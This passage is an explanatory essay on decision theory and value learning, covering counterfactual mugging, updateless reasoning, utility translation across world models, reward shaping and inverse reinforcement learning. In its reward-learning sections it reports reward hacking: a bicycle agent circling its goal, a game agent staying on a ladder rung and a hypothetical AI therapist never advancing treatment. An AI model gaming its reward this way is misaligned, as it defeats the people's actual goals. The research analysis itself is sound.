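### Disagreeing with one's own plan

Nesov points out that, had the woman known about the deal in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if she refused to pay. If she would otherwise refuse, the contract is worth up to 4,950 dollars to her before the toss. After tails, she would give a lawyer 90 dollars to get out of it, since that is cheaper than paying Omega 100.

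Tails was one of the two results she planned for, and she wants money as much as she did before. She turns against her plan because seeing tails removes the heads term from her calculation, and that term was her only reason for making the plan. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov and Dai published, calls this dynamic inconsistency and adds that an AI system with this problem would have an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

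Nesov's story can feel like a trick, and according to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant prefers an example about withholding information. Companies face a similar problem without a predictor like Omega. Suppose a journalist asks a spokeswoman whether her company is about to be sold, and before she finds out, the chance of a sale is 50%. If there is no sale, denying the rumour gains the company 10. But if there is a sale, a journalist who knows that she always denies false rumours will treat her silence as confirmation, and the company loses 100. Denying false rumours is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average, while never commenting is worth 0.

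On a day when there is no sale, she knows that denying one would gain her 10. If nobody will ever ask her again, she has no secret to protect by staying silent. But she still has to give up the 10 if she wants to be someone whose silence reveals nothing.

### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Later in 2009, Dai suggested a way to make sense of counting a world that one has ruled out. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four interpretations of the probability of a possible world:

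- only one world is real, and the probability is a belief about which one it is
- all the worlds are real, and the probability is a belief about which one the agent is in
- some worlds are more real than others, and the probability measures how real each one is
- all the worlds are real, and the probability measures how much the agent cares about each

Every interpretation has to explain where the probabilities come from before the agent has any evidence, and any particular choice of probabilities looks arbitrary. Dai leans towards the last interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

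Expected utility theory permits this interpretation because it uses only the product of a probability and a utility. The 0.5 in the mugging can then mean that the woman gives half of her concern to the heads world. Seeing tails tells her which world she is in, but it doesn't have to change how much she cares about the other one. If w is the share of her concern for the heads world, she should pay when 10,000w is more than 100(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 1%. On this view, an agent that stops caring about the heads world after seeing tails has changed its values.

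One commenter objected that if probabilities are only a matter of caring, he might as well care exclusively about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai asked whether he would really put all his money into lottery tickets. The commenter conceded that this was a good point, but added that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it had failed. That experience gave him a reason, independent of how much he cared about other worlds, to distrust wishful thinking. A newer post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, draws on Dai's work and agrees that a 10% chance of rain does not refer to any tangible fact, but that alone does not show that the number expresses a preference.

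The caring interpretation also assumes that all the possible worlds are real. Nesov's coin was always going to land tails, so someone who believes in only one world will think there is nobody in the heads world to care about, and she will need some other reason to pay.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_It independently devised a case that seems to give a reason to pay for a possibility already ruled out. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (Leong, 2026) restates it. Omega tosses a coin, tells a person how it landed and asks them for 100 dollars either way. It then pays them 10,000 dollars if it predicts that they would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

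| | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Refuse on both sides | 0 | 0 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 |

If the coin lands heads, the woman saves 100 dollars by refusing to pay, whatever she would have done after tails, just as a player in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma always gains by defecting. If she would reason the same way after tails, she gets nothing however the coin lands, while someone who would pay in either case is certain to end up 9,900 dollars ahead. According to a post on the Alignment Forum, this suggests that focusing only on the branch one is in is a mistake.

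Leong's new version raises the cost of refusing. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the person would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks for 1 dollar. After the person decides, Omega opens the envelope and, if the prediction is a refusal, does a million dollars' worth of damage to the person. Someone who would refuse whichever way the coin landed is certain to lose a million dollars, while someone who would pay either way loses 1 dollar.

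One sceptic replied that he did not care what happened to his other self, because that self did not exist. This overlooks that the envelope and the damage are both in the actual world. Another commenter thought that the new version had turned a bribe into extortion, and that paying extortionists encourages them. Leong answered that one should assume nobody will ever know and Omega will never try it again.

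These cases are a serious problem for causal decision theory, which recommends refusing because the prediction is already fixed. But they give much less support to paying in Nesov's case. Suppose the woman assigns probability m to making the same choice whichever way the coin landed. By evidential reasoning, paying is worth 10,000m − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − m), so she should pay if m is above 50.5%. She can pay purely for money she will receive in the actual world. Her world model has to include the ruled-out world, because she needs to consider what she would have done after tails, but her utility function can ignore anything that would have happened to her there.

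An evidential reasoner has more trouble relying on the similarity between her two choices when the prices differ. If Omega asks for 200 dollars after tails and 100 after heads, her paying on heads is weaker evidence that she would have paid on tails. Paying on both sides still guarantees at least 9,800 dollars. An agent that compares whole policies can see this directly, but the evidential reasoner has to estimate how closely her choices match.

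On LessWrong, a case is called "all-upside" if an updateless agent does better in its actual situation, and "mixed-upside" if the benefit goes to its other possible selves. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is all-upside and Nesov's mugging is mixed-upside, so someone can consistently pay in the first and refuse in the second.

### Reasons to keep the money

In the mugging, paying only makes the woman 100 dollars poorer in the actual world. One of Nesov's commenters asked people to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega apologises, saying they would have received 10,000 dollars if they were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argued that they would then wish they were that sort of person, so they should pay when the coin lands tails. But after tails, the woman has just as good a reason to be glad that she is the sort who refuses. The wish after heads is stronger because more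 money is involved, but weighing it against her gladness after tails already assumes that the heads outcome still counts after tails has come up.

Another commenter offered a more familiar case. A neighbour spends 100 dollars to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a 10,000-dollar prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Most of those who replied thought you should, since the ticket was worth 5,000 dollars when he bought it. However, the neighbour actually lost 100 dollars, so repaying him helps somebody who exists. Some of the appeal of paying Omega may also come from imagining that the game repeats. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers. A payer would then earn an average of 4,950 dollars per round in the actual world.

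Larger stakes make the loss harder to accept. One commenter imagined Omega saying that after heads it might have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence, but that after tails it wants you to murder 15 people. The usual answer was that anyone who seems to be in this situation has more likely gone insane. That is sensible advice, but another reader noted that it doesn't address what to do if you are sane. If the benefit after heads is great enough, a policy of obeying has the higher expected value, even though all 15 deaths occur in the actual world.

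#### The starting probabilities

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) is about where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from. An updateless agent has to decide which possibilities to count besides the two outcomes of the fair coin. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anybody who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega and its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%.

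The usual reply is that Omega has appeared, while nobody has any reason to believe in No-mega. But the woman has also seen the coin land tails. If she may use what she has learned about Omega, her critic can ask why she may not use what she has learned about the coin. If she may use neither, her decision depends on how likely she thought No-mega was before she had evidence about Omega or No-mega. A consistent updateless agent can accept this, since its starting probabilities are part of how it makes decisions. But it then gives up real money because of a starting probability that it cannot justify to anyone who started with a different one.

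The problem gets worse when the uncertainty is mathematical. In a variant on the Alignment Forum, Omega replaces the coin flip with whether a digit of pi is odd or even, choosing a digit too far along for the person to calculate, such as the 10,000th. Before she learns the digit, she might reasonably give each answer a probability of one half. Once she learns it, she knows the other answer was never possible, but a policy of paying requires her to count it anyway.

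#### Binding oneself in advance

A defender of ordinary updating can say that the woman's problem is that she had no contract. Anyone who foresees such a deal should sign up to it, and failing to foresee it is not a mistake. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne gave a defence of this kind when they studied agents who follow standard decision theory into disastrous sequences of choices. They argued that leading to disaster does not count against a decision rule if it happens only when agents cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates and thinks we should reject it.

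She could also resolve today to keep every bargain that she would have wanted to sign. This makes causal sense only if she does it before Omega makes its prediction, just as a player must commit to cooperating before somebody copies her. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* goes further and describes paying as cooperation with one's past self. This account leads to the same choices as the updateless view and may be easier to accept, because people already feel bound by promises. But the woman in Nesov's story never promised anything, so she would have to feel bound by a promise that her past self would have made.

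### Later doubts

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) criticised functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which is closely related to Dai's theory. In one of his examples, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of 1 dollar. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, but under the theory you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict you will leave you alone if you never pay. That is a good reason to become known as someone who never pays, but if you refuse once the threat has arrived, you accept ruin for the sake of a world in which the threat never came.

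Garrabrant, quoted in Leong's 2026 post, draws a much more radical conclusion from updateless reasoning. He thinks maximising expected utility is itself a mistake, because every argument he knows for it assumes that agents stop caring about worlds where their observations came out differently. One such argument uses the axiom of independence: if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The woman prefers keeping 100 dollars to losing it, yet before the toss she prefers the policy that loses it after tails. This does not clearly violate the axiom, because C is a prize of 10,000 dollars under one policy and nothing under the other. McAllister's formula shows that an updateless agent can still maximise expected utility if it evaluates whole policies, but Garrabrant's point is that such an agent no longer has the usual argument for doing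 so.

Dai has become less confident too. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is "really not sure" whether the theory is on the right track, and lists problems he considers mostly wide open. Nobody knows how to extend the theory properly to mathematical facts such as the digit of pi. It also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out which other agents' decisions match its own, which humans cannot do.

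Another problem on Dai's list involves a population of mostly updateless agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 90% of the population cooperates, the causal agents defect, and the payoffs are those used earlier for the near-copy. A cooperator gets an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a defector gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A causal agent in this population has no obvious reason to become updateless. One commenter replied that you always benefit when others wrongly believe your choice will match theirs, and that this is not a flaw in updateless decision theory, just as the profits of undetected cheating are not a flaw in honesty. Dai was not persuaded that this settled the matter.

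He also points out that people seem to have indexical values, which refer to the person who holds them. The woman may want money for herself as she is now, not for whoever she would have been after heads. Dai's theory cannot represent this preference because its utility function ranks whole worlds without marking any position in them as "me". If she has this preference, she has good reason to keep her 100 dollars after tails, and deleting the heads outcomes then costs her nothing. But if she deletes them before the coin lands, the contract to pay Omega will look like an expected loss of 50 dollars, and she will turn down a free offer worth 4,950 dollars on average.

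## Distinctions discarded before new options appear

If the woman has not yet heard of Omega and deletes everything that follows heads, she loses nothing until somebody offers her the contract. The constant-shift proof assumes that the options and the world model stay fixed, but real agents discover new options and revise their models.

### Translating utility into a new world model

De Blanc proposed handling an ontological crisis by translating the agent's utility function from its old world model into the new one. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The utility function scores the states of the old model.

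The translation is a map that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and chooses the two together, so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For each action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and states that map to each other should give similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best maps have the smallest total divergence.

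In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several answers, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column shows what the same map would do with a different goal.

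| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, which de Blanc thought the most plausible answer. The method distinguishes the inner squares, which all look the same, by how many steps each is from the ends.

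De Blanc's method for translating a utility function from an old model to a new one cannot distinguish two states that predict exactly the same things. Suppose the old model contains two sealed rooms that look and behave alike, but being in one is worth 1 and being in the other is worth 0. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, so the states' labels are irrelevant, and the matching ignores utility. If the new model also has two such rooms, pairing each room with its original gives a perfect match, but so does swapping them. A search from random starting points is as likely to find the swap, which would make the agent prefer the worse room.

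The new model might instead have a single state for both rooms. Let p be the share of that state that the map assigns to the better room. If we start in the better room and translate into the new model and back, we return to the better room with probability p. From the worse room, we return to the worse room with probability 1 − p. The mismatch for each action is therefore

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. The merged room gets a utility of 0.5, even if the agent has good evidence that it is in the better one, because the calculation ignores its beliefs about where it is.

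Kosoy sketched an alternative in a review of Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*. The designer defines rewards on one fixed starting model, and each hypothesis about the world includes its own map to that model. Two hypotheses can predict the same observations but differ on whether the agent is in the better or the worse room. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and doesn't have to infer the map from predictions. Kosoy did not settle what such an agent could be sure of learning when no observation separates the hypotheses.

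### A door to the better room

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to be in either room, and it rescores both as 0.5. The rescoring does no harm while the rooms stay sealed. Then a door appears that leads to the better room, whichever room the agent is in, and using it reduces the agent's utility by 0.2.

| | Original utility | Both rooms rescored as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
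| Use the door | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

An agent with the original utility function uses the door. The rescored agent stays, which is 0.3 worse under the original function, and it has no reason to reconsider because staying scores 0.2 higher under its new function.

The figure of 0.5 was a correct average for an agent that did not know where it was. The mistake was to attach that figure permanently to the rooms. Averaging out hidden variables, as in the example with Left and Right, avoids this by giving each action its own average, but someone has to calculate the average for the door from the original function.

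The rescored agent would also undervalue information. With the original function, a free test that identified the room would let the agent pay for the door only when it needed to. That would raise its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the test is worth up to 0.1 to that agent, but the rescored agent would give it no value.

### When a distinction is worth storing

Keeping a distinction takes memory and computation. Let c be that cost in units of utility. Let q be the probability that an option will appear for which the distinction changes the choice, and let L be the average loss from choosing without it. Discarding the distinction saves c and loses qL on average, so it is worth keeping when

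qL > c

For the two rooms, L is 0.3. If the door has a 10% chance of appearing, the agent should keep the distinction as long as the loss from doing so is less than 0.03. If several options might make the distinction matter, the agent should multiply each option's loss by that option's probability and add the results.

An agent can also use a simplified utility function from day to day and keep the original in an archive. Suppose keeping the archive lowers utility by 0.001 and restoring the original lowers it by 0.05. If the door has a 10% chance of appearing, the expected loss is 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.006, a fifth of the expected loss from deletion. But something has to prompt the agent to consult the archive, since the simplified function rates the door as a loss of 0.2.

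The agent has to estimate q and L before it deletes anything, because afterwards it has no standard by which staying in the room is a loss. It may also set q too low, since it cannot list options that nobody has thought of. If L has no limit, the rule has the same problem as Yudkowsky's demons, because even a tiny q would justify keeping almost anything.

The cost c may be much smaller than it first appears. In his own review of *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth compares a world model to a program that can generate an infinite list but calculates only the items requested. Utility can work the same way. If total utility is a sum with a term f(Xᵢ) for each variable Xᵢ, and a decision affects only X₃, the agent needs to calculate only f(X₃) for each option. One short rule about people's happiness can therefore cover billions of people, and the agent does no calculation for anyone its choices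 don't affect. This shortcut depends on additive utility, so an average utilitarian cannot use it.

### Reward changes that preserve the best policy

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out which changes to a reward function are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing the best policy if it has the form

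γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, assigns any number the designer likes to each state. With finitely many states, the extra rewards over an endless run cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state is left. Every policy starts there, so the extra rewards shift the value of every policy by the same constant.

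For example, let γ be 0.9, and let places A and B have potentials of 0 and 10. Going from A to B earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later. The round trip adds no reward. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults in reward design to bonuses that lack this form. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle earned a reward for getting closer to a goal. The agent circled the goal instead of reaching it, and collected the reward again on each approach.

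A change to the rewards without this form could make the agent choose a worse policy, unless it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number or the designer knows more about the environment.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theorem to agents that are still learning what environment they are in, with potentials that can depend on everything the agent has seen. In one of their examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed and does not know whether a nearby bush has better food. A designer can use potentials to reward it for gathering information without changing which way of exploring is best. A reward term can therefore have no effect on which behavior is best, even when the agent discovers its options as it goes.

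### What survives a change of environment

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. It cannot detect a change to the reward that leaves the behaviour the same, however much behaviour it observes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which changes these are in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Besides changes based on potentials, they include redistributing reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same.

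Suppose an action leads to a garden or a cellar with equal probability. The garden is really worth 1 and the cellar 0, so the action is worth 0.5. Rewards of 0 for the garden and 1 for the cellar give the same average, and so do rewards of 1,001 and −1,000. All three sets of rewards fit the expert's behaviour equally well, as long as the expert cannot change the odds.

Only some hidden changes remain harmless in a new environment. In the table, "yes" means that the best policy is sure to stay the same.

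| Change to the reward | New starting state | New effects of actions | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add rewards based on a potential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Redistribute reward among an action's results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change rewards in places the agent cannot reach | No | No | Yes |

With potentials, the agent's discount factor has to match the one in the formula. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 receives the extra rewards from the example with A and B, a round trip earns it 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, so it has a reason to keep going back and forth.

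A new starting state causes trouble only if it makes new states reachable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this kind of transfer as trivial, but it assumes that the learner knows what the expert would do in every state. A learner with only recordings of the expert has no information about states the expert could never reach.

The same paper presumed that a learned reward would still produce roughly the right behaviour in a very similar environment, but left the question for later work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this is not guaranteed, however small the change in the effects of actions or in the discount factor. If the chance of reaching the garden rises from 50% to 51%, the action's true value rises to 0.51. Rewards of 1,001 and −1,000 would instead give it a value of 20.51, and reversing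 those two rewards would give −19.51.

This result allows rewards of any size. But if we know that the garden and the cellar are both worth between 0 and 1, the action's value at 51% must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Skalse and colleagues also point out that their strongest result applies only when the reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does here.

Options can also disappear. An agent that learns from an expert who always takes the best action learns little about how the other actions compare. Suppose three roads are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the expert always takes the first. Values of 10, 0 and 5 would fit the demonstrations just as well. If a flood closes the first road, an agent that learned those values takes the third and gets 0 instead of 5.

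Observing the expert in a second environment can reveal the missing distinctions. Suppose a learner can work out an action's exact value from how often a slightly erratic expert chooses it. In the original environment the value is 0.5, and in one where the garden has a 60% chance it is 0.6. If g and k are the rewards for the garden and the cellar, then

0.5g + 0.5k = 0.5

0.6g + 0.4k = 0.6

The only solution is g = 1 and k = 0.

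Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. The learner first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should add most to what it knows. The researchers proved that the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

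The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In an environment outside the available set, an error may remain that no further demonstrations can remove. For example, if two rooms stay sealed in every available environment, the learner could watch the expert forever without finding out which one the expert prefers.

### Means that look like ends

People's choices can also hide the difference between what they want for its own sake and what they want for its effects. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables more, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. As long as those are the only foods on offer, an assistant can serve her correctly without knowing which is true.

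Suppose Alice values the taste of ice cream at 3 and the taste of vegetables at 1, but vegetables add 4 for health. Ice cream is then worth 3 in total and vegetables 5. If an ice cream becomes available that tastes the same as the ordinary kind and is as healthy as vegetables, it is worth 7. An assistant that has recorded only that Alice likes vegetables will keep serving them, and she will get 5 instead of 7.

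An agent can lose much more when it can repeat the means without ever reaching the end. Marklund and colleagues analyse a three-state environment that can be pictured as fishing. The agent waits for a bite, which has a 1% chance of coming at each step. Reeling in the line then gives a reward of −1, and landing the fish gives a reward of 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, so the best policy averages a reward of 99/102, or about 0.97, per step.

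Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 for reeling instead of −1. Under this reward, landing each fish earns 101 over 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. Reeling forever without landing anything earns 1 per step, so the agent does that. The error is only one-fiftieth the size of the prize, but it leads the agent to a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

They also proved that a standard way of learning rewards from human comparisons can produce this mistake. Many methods show people two short clips of behaviour and assume they prefer the one with more reward. But people may also consider what is likely to happen next. If they compare single steps in this way, the learned reward for a state equals all the reward they expect to follow from it, plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the actual reward and this expected future reward.

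In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could fail in a similar way. Treatment for compulsive handwashing starts with the patient resisting for about a minute and works up to longer periods. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success and gets nothing more once the patient is cured, it may maximize its reward by never moving on to longer periods.

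The paper's proof that disaster must follow covers only the three-state environment. In the game and therapist cases, as in that environment, the agent cannot reach the real goal often but can repeat a step towards it. Adding rewards based on a potential would avoid the problem, because the agent would lose what it had gained by going back to repeat the step.

### People one will never meet

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth writes that he values the happiness of people his choices will never significantly affect. A utility function that leaves those people out predicts his behaviour as well as one that includes them, so a system that learns his values from his choices has no reason to include them.

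A system acting on someone's behalf might have options he lacks. Suppose it can either make him more comfortable, which he values at 1, or help 1,000 people in a distant city whom he could never have helped himself. If he values each person's gain at 0.01, helping them is worth 10 to him. If the system gives their gains zero weight, it chooses his comfort, and the outcome is worth 9 less to him.

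New options are a large part of what makes such a system useful. In her review, Kosoy asks how an AI system could do better than its user if it had the same goals and starting beliefs. She answers that the system can act and observe in ways the user cannot, including by running programs on a computer. The user's past choices provide the least evidence about these new options.

The system could generalise from how he treats the strangers he meets. But his choices could affect every stranger in its data, so the data cannot show whether he cares about people in general or only about those he can affect.

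The system could also ask him, or give him a choice that affects the city. If he would give up 5 units of comfort to help the 1,000 people, the weight could be 0.01 but not zero. Until it learns this, the system should treat both weights as possible. If it assigns them equal probability, helping the city has an expected value to him of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 1 for his comfort.
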